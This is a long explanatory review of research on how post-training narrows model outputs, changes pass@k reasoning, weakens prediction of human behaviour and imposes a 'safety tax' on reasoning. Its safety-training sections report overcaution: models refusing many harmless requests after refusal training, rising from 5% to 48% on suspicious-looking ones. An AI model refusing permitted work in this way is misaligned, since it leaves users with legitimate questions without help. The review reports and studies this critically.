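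Removing the template can reduce accuracy. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.4% to 23.9% when they tested it without one. The drop seems to come mainly from the mismatch between training and testing, because the model scored 43.6% when they used plain instructions for both. Its answers were also more varied than the templated model's on eight of nine tasks. Some of the extra variety from prompts without a template may be useless, though, because an assistant without its usual cues may stray from the request.

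Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer immediately by giving them an empty reasoning section, and concluded that this did not restore any diversity. That is roughly true on most tasks. On GSM8K, for example, semantic diversity was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without.

But their own scores for summaries contradict the conclusion. For Reddit posts, removing the reasoning raised diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got much worse. The judge had preferred the Think model's summaries of these articles to the reference summaries 98% of the time. Without the reasoning, that fell to 50%. Much of the recovered diversity may therefore come from bad summaries.

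These scores also complicate the explanation based on training data. On the Reddit and CNN tasks, the Think line's SFT checkpoint was slightly more varied without reasoning than Instruct's SFT checkpoint, so the difference between the two lines on those tasks may come from the reasoning rather than the data. The data explanation is better supported on TruthfulQA, where Think's SFT checkpoint scored 0.106 without reasoning, far below Instruct's 0.327.

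The two studies are compatible because Yun and colleagues changed how the request looked, while Karouzos and colleagues changed whether the model reasoned before answering. The template could be responsible for part of the loss in Olmo 3. Finding out how much would require testing the base and post-trained models with and without the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made most of the same comparison in their study of calibration.

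### Why rewards concentrate the answers

RLHF would narrow a model's answers even if the training worked perfectly. The reason lies in the best solution to its objective, which follows in a few steps. For a single prompt, with π₀ again as the starting model and β as the weight of the KL penalty, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

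$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. Under this best policy, the odds between two answers a and b are

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

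With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the starting model gave that answer 1% of the time and the other 99% of the time, the best policy would give it 99.6% of the time. If one of ten equally likely answers had a reward just 0.3 higher than the rest, its probability would rise from 10% to 69%.

Real models are usually less extreme, because training stops before it reaches the optimum. At that optimum, which is the same for DPO, answers with equal rewards keep their original odds relative to each other, so variety among them should survive. But a reward model rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so RLHF can turn a slight preference for a certain tone into near uniformity.

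In RLVR, every correct answer can earn the same reward, so the objective does not favor one over another. Training can still narrow the range of correct answers a model produces. One possible reason is clipping, which tends to make likely tokens more likely, according to Shao and colleagues. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning reduced diversity on GSM8K by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's level.

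SFT uses no reward, so the formula doesn't apply to it. A model that perfectly imitates its training answers will produce answers as varied as those it was trained on, which is why training on two million answers from two similar teachers can reduce its output diversity so much.

### Predicting what people do

If post-training concentrates a model on answers people approve of, it may make the model worse at predicting people, who often do things others would not approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this on 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families, using 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over a sum of money that shrinks with each delay. They gave each model the history of a game, read the probabilities it assigned to choices such as "accept" and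 "reject", and measured how well these correlated with what the players did.

| Setting | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the post-trained model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models predicted play better in 213 of the 235 comparisons in the four repeated games, but the post-trained models predicted better on one-shot games and lotteries. The advantage also switched within the bargaining game, where post-trained models predicted the first round better in 61 of 93 comparisons and base models predicted later rounds better in 82 of 86.

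Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training makes models predict what people should do rather than what they actually do. In one-shot games, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by switching alone. People's choices in these games were also fairly close to it. In games with several rounds, people retaliate, return favours and build reputations.

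The post-trained models won on the simpler tasks, which a general loss of ability would not explain. The prompt format doesn't explain the base models' wins either, since they still won by about five to one when both models received the same plain text.

The evidence is less independent than the score of 213 to 22 makes it look, because Qwen models supplied 97 of the 235 comparisons. The team also excluded about half of the 480 possible comparisons, mostly because a model put too little probability on the available choices or because neither model predicted well. A post-trained model's predictions could also correlate less well with people's decisions simply because its probabilities are too extreme, though that can't easily explain why post-trained models won on the one-shot games.

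In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of behaviour. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. They measured how much probability Qwen, Llama and Olmo models assigned to each response. The base model predicted the responses better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison.

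The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Among Qwen's instruction-tuned models, the effect grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

Binz and colleagues found that the models' most likely choice matched people's less often after post-training. Narrower output can't fully explain this, because making the same choices more probable would not have reduced the match. Post-training also changed which response was most likely.

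Post-training can have the opposite effect if its data has a different purpose. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in earlier experiments, predicted human behaviour 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model on tasks it had not been trained on. The loss in ordinary assistants therefore comes from what developers train them to do, not from further training itself.

### When narrowing is intended

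Developers often want a model to produce a narrower range of outputs, with fewer wrong sums, insults and dangerous instructions. A user who asks for a fact also doesn't need five different answers. The loss of diversity matters more for stories, advice on contested questions and simulations of people, where several answers can be good or the user needs the variation itself.

On PRISM's contested topics, both Olmo 3 lines kept only 22% of the base model's semantic diversity, a measure that doesn't track which viewpoints disappeared. On the measure of contradiction, the final Think model's answers still leaned slightly toward disagreement with each other, while Instruct's leaned slightly toward agreement. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's disagreement reflected several viewpoints or inconsistency.

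Dierking and colleagues distinguish a narrow default from a loss of steerability, the ability to adopt another perspective when asked. It is fine for a cooking assistant to suggest meat by default if it switches when a user says they are vegan. One-sided training on cultural values made their models harder to steer. It also shifted the default to the favoured side, within a small part of the first pass through the SFT data. Under RLHF and DPO, models lost more steerability when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker. The effects also spread to questions about work and family, which the training had left out.

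The extra training on recognition restored much of the steerability but left the default mostly the same. A developer can therefore choose a narrow default without giving up the model's ability to follow other views.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several perspectives in a model's default answers. The developer specifies how often each perspective should appear, and training maximises reward while staying close to those proportions. In theory, this changes only the balance between perspectives. Within each perspective, answers keep the same relative odds as under ordinary RLHF, so the model would still concentrate on high-reward answers.

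## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, judged by one attempt or by many

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually raises the share of problems a model solves on the first attempt, but it can lower the share it solves at least once in a hundred attempts. A model that gives much the same answer every time gains little from extra attempts. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether this drop counts as damage to reasoning.

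### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves each with probability 0.2 on each attempt. After training, the model always solves one and never solves the other.

| Average share solved within k attempts | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Trained model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

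The trained model leads for up to three attempts and trails from the fourth. These figures are pass@k, which the M42 study used with k = 20. If pᵢ is the chance of solving problem i in one attempt, then over N problems

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over all the problems in a benchmark. It equals ordinary accuracy when k = 1. When k is large, a problem the model solves on 5% of attempts counts almost as much as one it always solves.

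Testers have to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly k answers and checking for a right one gives only a yes or no for each problem, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns is very noisy. The standard method draws n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the c right ones:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain no right one. With 2 right answers out of 10, there are 210 ways to pick four answers and 70 of them miss both, so the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or 67%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over repeated draws. But Hariri, Samandar and colleagues say in *Don't Pass@k* that pass@k often gives unstable rankings when there are few samples.

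### Where the curves crossed

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started the dispute. In mathematics, the team mainly compared Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 with versions the SimpleRL project had trained with GRPO. They also tested programming and visual mathematics, where the starting models were already instruction-tuned. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, at a temperature of 0.6. The team drew 128 answers per problem on tests such as Math-500 and 1,024 on AIME 2024.

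The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among the base model's 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but narrows the set it can solve at all. They reported that Dang and colleagues had earlier seen pass@k fall during reinforcement learning, in a small experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K.

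Less random sampling explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, the trained model improved slightly but still fell behind.

The prompt probably exaggerated the trained models' early lead. Without examples in the prompt, the base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical replies. Suppose two models are each right half the time, but software can read only half of one model's right answers. With one attempt, that model scores 25% and the other scores 50%. With sixteen attempts, they score 99% and nearly 100%. Learning the answer format can produce a large lead that fades as k grows, but it can't make the trained model score below its base.

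Yue and colleagues also state that base models win at large k on all benchmarks, but their own later experiment does not fully support this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems, held back 821 others, and tested the model during training.

| GRPO training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Held-back problems, pass@1 (%) | Held-back problems, pass@256 (%) | Math-500, pass@256 (%) |
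|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, the model still beat its base on Math-500 at 256 attempts, as did models trained with five other algorithms. The clear loss came between steps 150 and 450, when first-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-back ones, and pass@256 on the held-back problems fell by more than 4 points. This looks more like the result of training too long on a small set of problems than an unavoidable effect of reinforcement learning.

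### Right answers from bad reasoning

Lucky guesses probably inflated some MedCalc scores in the M42 study, and they can also inflate scores when a model gets many attempts at a problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, the team first removed questions that a model could sometimes guess without any working. The base model had at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 remaining problems, leaving out one ambiguous case, and the trained model to 4 of 6. So the base model's successes are mostly not flukes, but the AIME counts are far too small to rank the two models. Programming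 is better evidence because a guess will rarely pass all the unit tests, and the curves crossed there too.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu et al., 2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and the researchers checked the judge's reliability by hand. On this measure, the RL-trained model DAPO-Qwen-32B scored higher than its base model for every number of attempts k up to 1,024.

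They also explain how a reward for the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose half of a model's solutions are sound, and sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.6. Sound solutions receive 0.3 more than that on average and flawed ones 0.3 less, so GRPO shifts the model towards sound reasoning, even though a flawed solution that reaches the right answer still receives the full reward.

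This argument is about the average quality of reasoning, not how many problems a model can solve. The measure also counts incomplete solutions as incorrect, so a base model that skips steps can be marked wrong on a problem it is able to solve. Wen and colleagues' result is good evidence that RLVR improves written reasoning, but weaker evidence that it lets a model solve more problems.

### Are the crossings real?

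Neighbouring points on a pass@k curve come from the same answers, so a few unlucky problems can lower many of them at once. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) counts a crossing only if the trained model is clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one, based on a 95% confidence band for the entire curve.

Yang retested four of the SimpleRL models from Yue and colleagues' study on 1,000 problems. All four models' score curves visibly crossed those of their base models, at between 25 and 74 attempts. Only Qwen2.5-7B's crossing met the standard, and it did so barely and no longer met it after a correction for testing many models.

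The test often misses small losses, so the other crossings may not be due to chance. Yang estimated that for another model, ProRL-1.5B, testing 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would detect a real loss only 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts because the losses are concentrated in a few problems.

The token limit can matter even more. Yang tested DeepScaleR against its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems with three different limits.

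| Token limit | Starting model's answers cut off (%) | DeepScaleR's answers cut off (%) | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at the largest k (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6 | 12.2 | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) |
| 16,000 | 15.5 | 1.9 | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) |
| 32,000 | 5.6 | 0.4 | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) |

Raising the token limit so that the starting model could finish its answers removed more than half of the trained model's first-attempt lead. The low limit had also hidden the trained model's loss when both models got many attempts. Only the crossing at 32,000 tokens, where the starting model overtook the trained one as attempts increased, met Yang's standard. On programming problems, a low limit instead made the trained models look worse. DeepScaleR and ProRL both scored below their starting model at every number of attempts (k) with a 2,000-token limit, but neither showed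 a clear loss at 8,000.

Yang's cleanest test used 1,060 competition problems, with duplicates of DeepScaleR's training problems removed, and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The starting models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning that followed.

| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Crossing met the standard |
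|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | yes |
| ProRL 1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | yes |
| AceReason 7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | no |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | no |

ProRL argued that longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks lets a model solve problems its starting model can't. In this test, the ProRL model had the largest gain at one attempt but still solved fewer problems than its starting model at 128 attempts. But the test covered only competition mathematics, so the argument may hold for other kinds of task.

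Losses of 2 points are also smaller than the effect sampling settings can have. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), an RL-trained Qwen3-4B model's pass@256 on 120 AIME problems was 58.3%, 61.4% and 59.1% at three sampling temperatures.

### Problems that drop out

In Yang's test, results on two AIME 2024 problems moved in opposite directions, which the averages don't show. The starting model solved each problem in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. The same pattern appeared in each half of the attempts, so it wasn't sampling luck.

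The starting model solved 33 problems that ProRL never did. The 2.1-point deficit implies that ProRL solved about 11 that the starting model never did. Yang reports that removing the 33 problems eliminates the crossing, but at 128 attempts it has to, because the deficit there is the problems lost minus the problems gained, and removing the 33 leaves only gains. Some of the 33 may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 128 attempts on average will fail all of the next 128 about 37% of the time.

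The wrong answers are more convincing evidence of a real change. On the lost problems, over 99% of the trained models' answers finished normally, so the token limit and answer format did not cause the failures. More than half gave the same wrong answer, compared with about a third on problems of similar difficulty. On one problem, the trained model worked out the step it needed, expressed doubt about it, and returned to the wrong answer, which it gave in 125 of 128 attempts. Yang also gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of correct solutions to some of the problems it failed most persistently, and it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

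*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests a reason. GRPO gets almost no signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight will contain no correct answer. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the same weights, and the model can stop producing the rare correct solution before it has learned from it.

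### Can training add problems?

All of these comparisons show gains as well as losses. AceReason stopped solving 14 of the 1,060 problems but started solving more than 20 others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues from theory that every gain at one attempt brings a loss at many, but AceReason showed no overall loss within 128 attempts.

The way results are averaged can determine whether training appears to help or harm a model. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that after GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B no longer solved 6.3% of problems and newly solved 5.4%, with 256 attempts at each. These figures are averages over five tests, weighted equally even though AIME has 30 questions and Math-500 has 500. When each problem is weighted equally instead, the model lost 13 problems and gained 17.

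*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems through training and found that some unsolved ones became solvable. As training continued, a larger number stopped being solvable, which matches the pattern in Yue and colleagues' training run. When the researchers trained only on the hardest problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

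The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), applying it directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, while applying it after SFT only made the model more reliable at what it could already do. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested tasks that take several rounds of interaction. In one category, the RL-trained model solved more tasks within 64 attempts than the base model did, and the SFT model solved fewer than the base model. In another category, reinforcement learning made no difference. This second study used only one sampling temperature.

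SFT did much better than GRPO with many attempts in Yang's controlled experiment. Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by SFT and by four versions of GRPO, then tested the models on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hard ones. At one attempt, SFT added 12 points and the main GRPO version added 23. The GRPO models all fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems than it did, though only one of these crossings met Yang's standard. The SFT model stayed ahead of the base model throughout and ended up solving 24 more problems, but it had the advantage of learning from written solutions that the GRPO models never saw. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts.

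In Yang's experiment, SFT increased the number of problems the model solved but cut the average number of different answers per problem from 18.2 to 8.6.

### One answer, or many with a checker

If a base model overtakes its trained version only at 25 attempts, that hardly matters to someone who reads a single answer. In Yang's cleanest test, all four trained models did better on the first attempt, by 4 to 11 points. The risk is in the few problems where a trained model now repeats the same mistake, because a user who asks again gets the same wrong answer and may think it is reliable.

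A system that can check its answers, with unit tests for example, may do better with the base model than with the trained one if it can make enough attempts. It may do better still by using both models. In the two-problem example, four attempts by the base model solve 59% on average and four by the trained model solve 50%, but two attempts by each solve 68%. Without a reliable checker, the system can't use most of the base model's advantage. If it picks the most common answer, it won't pick a correct one that appears only once in 128 attempts.

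A crossing is stronger evidence of damage when the starting model solved the lost problems more often. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *Tsinghua paper does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity*, pointed out that a model can produce any text given enough samples, so turning success at a very high k into success at the first attempt is a real achievement. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of solving it, and losing that chance hardly counts as damage to reasoning. Falling from 14 successes in 128 attempts to none is a real loss. But in Yang's cleanest test, no trained model lost more than about 3% of the problems, even counting those its starting model had solved only once.

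## Experiments that add safety or helpfulness training and retest reasoning

Researchers can test a model's reasoning, add a single round of safety or helpfulness training, and repeat the same test. Any change larger than the noise then comes from the added training. Comparing finished models can't link a loss in reasoning to a particular round of training.

This still doesn't show which part of the step mattered. A thousand refusals differ from a thousand mathematics solutions in subject, but also in length, wording and quality, and the number of passes through them matters too. Isolating the safety content would require a second copy of the model M, trained on harmless examples that match the refusals in number, length and style:

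$$\text{effect of safety content}=S(M+\text{safety data})-S(M+\text{matched harmless data})$$

None of the safety experiments below includes this control. Their evidence about the cause comes from varying the safety data or the training method.

### The safety tax

Training for reasoning can damage safety, which is one reason developers add safety training afterwards. In *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to imitate long reasoning generally became less helpful and less harmless. According to the 2025 version of their paper, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct refused 95% of plainly harmful requests, while s1.1-32B, a reasoning model made from it, refused 49%. The score on following precise instructions fell from 77% to 37%. Among the larger models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B was an exception, resisting disguised harmful requests slightly better than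 the Llama assistant it came from.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tried to restore the safety of s1.1-32B by SFT on two sets of 1,000 examples. In DirectRefusal, every reasoning trace is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the traces are long and vary by request. In one, the model spends several paragraphs considering a request for classified information about FBI investigations before it declines. Training updated all the weights over five passes through the data and took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors.

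| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Math-500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen instruct model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, made from it | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but they lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, to below that of the Qwen assistant the model started from. SafeChain halved harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7 points. The 7-point drop amounts to 3 questions on AIME, 14 on GPQA and 21 on Math-500, so its size is uncertain, but all three scores fell.

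Huang and colleagues called this loss the safety tax and concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results for two other reasoning models, both built on the same Qwen assistant, make that conclusion doubtful. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO-32B's accuracy by 8 points, but the model's rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO-32B didn't become any safer, greater safety can't explain its loss of accuracy.

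The other model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, lost only 1 point on GPQA after SafeChain. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, and Huang and colleagues suspected that data close to a model's own style damages reasoning less. But SafeChain also reduced this model's harmful answers only modestly, from 50.7% to 42.1%, so the smaller loss could reflect a smaller change in behaviour.

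### Safety itself, or unfamiliar answers?

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the idea about style more directly. They had s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and the refusals in three safety datasets in its own words, then trained it on either the original or the rewritten text. If a rewrite ran too long or commented on the task, they kept the original. The requests and the decisions to refuse them were meant to stay the same, so this comes fairly close to changing only the style.

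Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning and knowledge tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| s1.1-7B after safety training (%) | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safe responses, original data | Safe responses, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
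| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |

Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples avoided about three quarters of the loss, while safety fell by only 3 points. Most of the loss therefore came from how the refusals were written. It's less clear that unfamiliar wording was the cause, because rewriting also replaced one sentence, repeated in every example, with varied and probably longer reasoning. STAR-1 already contained varied reasoning by another model, and rewriting it helped by only 3.4 points. It should have helped more if unfamiliar wording were the main problem, so DirectRefusal's repetition and short reasoning seem more damaging.

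Some of the lost accuracy may also come from refusals rather than failed reasoning. After DirectRefusal, the model wrongly refused about half of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Xie and colleagues also compared the models' answers to Math-500 before and after training, and attributed the low overlap in wording to repeated refusal phrases. A model that answers an algebra problem with "I should not answer this question" scores zero on it, even if it could still solve the problem. The model trained on the original R1-ACT data scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would score about 10%, so many of its replies probably contained no answer the software could read.

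The study's scores also differ widely from those reported elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on Math-500 in this study, but 71.0% on MATH in the Olmo 3 report. Xie and colleagues limited replies to 5,000 tokens, which could cut off long reasoning, though an ordinary assistant rarely writes that much. They also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal with the same learning rate and number of passes as Huang and colleagues. The model then scored 74.4% on Math-500, compared with 48.8% in the earlier study. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends heavily on how the models are trained or tested.

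Accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number of original DirectRefusal examples rose from 100 to 600. In a separate test that always used 600 examples, accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. The 16.4% and 29.0% results both appear to come from 600 original examples, so a difference of a dozen points between runs is weak evidence of a real effect.

Most of those examples were unnecessary for teaching refusal. Training on just ten examples from DirectRefusal raised the rate of safe responses from 38% to 89%, and training on ten from STAR-1 raised it to 98%. But both models then refused many harmless requests, so a model can score well on safety by refusing indiscriminately. Xie and colleagues did not report reasoning scores for either model.

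### Changing fewer weights

Short refusals need not do much harm if the training can change the model only in limited ways. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used direct refusals with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. LoRA matched full training on safety and kept reasoning close to the original model's level. For a weight matrix W, it learns two thin matrices, B and A:

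$$W'=W+BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts only about 131,000 numbers. The paper's explanation is that refusing takes a simple, low-rank change, while full training makes larger changes that also disturb reasoning. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) also found that LoRA had advantages over full training, and treated the loss of general ability as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

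Xie and colleagues found a similar result with a memory-saving version of LoRA. After training on rewritten refusals, s1.1-7B gave 98.7% safe responses and averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above its starting score. Their comparison with the original refusals is less useful. The model trained on those has five scores identical to the starting model's, including the one on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions, while others differ, which suggests a copying error. The result for rewritten refusals doesn't depend on that comparison, and it clearly shows added safety with no measured loss of reasoning.

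### Safety rewards with reasoning practice

The experiments above used SFT. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mainly used reinforcement learning, after a short warm-up on 100 safety examples. A language model graded each response to a harmful request on whether its reasoning assessed the danger, whether anything in it was harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agreed, and whether the refusal offered useful advice. The training also included mathematics, programming and general problems with their own rewards.

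Their method also edits the updates. At each step, the safety data suggests one change to the weights, g_s, and the reasoning problems suggest another, g_r. If the two conflict, their inner product is negative, and the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g_s^{\text{new}}=g_s-\frac{g_s\cdot g_r}{g_r\cdot g_r}\,g_r\qquad\text{when } g_s\cdot g_r<0$$

Suppose a model had only two weights, with g_s = (3, −1) and g_r = (0, 2). The inner product is −2, so the safety change becomes (3, 0). This keeps the change to the first weight, which doesn't affect reasoning, and drops the change to the second, which would harm it. The guarantee covers only small steps and the kinds of reasoning problems in the training data.

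The table shows average scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge for R1-Distill-Qwen models. The other two methods are SFT on STAR-1 and ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward.

| General average (%) | Before | After SAVeR² | After STAR-1 | After ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.9 | 47.4 | 43.5 | 44.2 |
| 7B | 65.5 | 64.8 | 61.5 | 61.7 |
| 14B | 73.3 | 73.8 | 68.7 | 72.5 |

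With SAVeR², the average safety score rose from 31% to 83% at 1.5B, from 44% to 93% at 7B and from 61% to 94% at 14B. (The paper gives the 14B model's starting average as 65.8%, but the model's eight scores average 60.8%.) One AIME question moves the general average by 0.7 points, so the small changes in the SAVeR² column mean little. But the general average doesn't show that the 7B model scored lower on programming after training, solving 56 of 166 LiveCodeBench problems, down from 66.

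A stable average also doesn't show that the safety training was harmless, because the reasoning practice could have repaired damage as it happened, much as pretraining text did in PPO-ptx. Sun and colleagues did not train a model on the reasoning problems alone. When they left the reasoning problems out, the 7B model's score fell from 92.8% to 90.6% on Math-500 and from 39.8% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. Ordinary GRPO lowered the general average by 1 to 4 points. Even safety training without protection can therefore do far less damage than DirectRefusal did to s1.1, at least in mathematics.

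The method made the model refuse more harmless requests. The main safety scores at 7B match those of a version that refused 48% of harmless requests written to look suspicious, up from 5% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced this to 22%, with slightly lower safety scores. A user with a legitimate question about medicines or weapons history would probably notice the extra refusals sooner than a one-point change on Math-500.

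### Raising the strength of alignment

Instead of comparing a model before and after training, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, varied the strength of preference optimisation after training had finished. They started with base models that had received SFT on conversations, then trained a small additional layer by DPO on answers rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. At each token, they combined the scores from the model with and without that layer:

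$$h_\lambda=\lambda\,h_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,h_{\text{SFT}}$$

Setting λ to 0 gives the SFT model, and setting it to 1 gives the DPO model. Values above 1 exaggerate what DPO changed. If the SFT model gives one token odds of 2 to 1 over another and the DPO model gives it 4 to 1, the odds at λ = 2 are 8 to 1. This approximates retraining with the KL penalty's weight divided by λ.

| Strength (λ) | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
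|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 54.3 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 58.4 | 56.9 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 57.9 | 59.6 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 54.7 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

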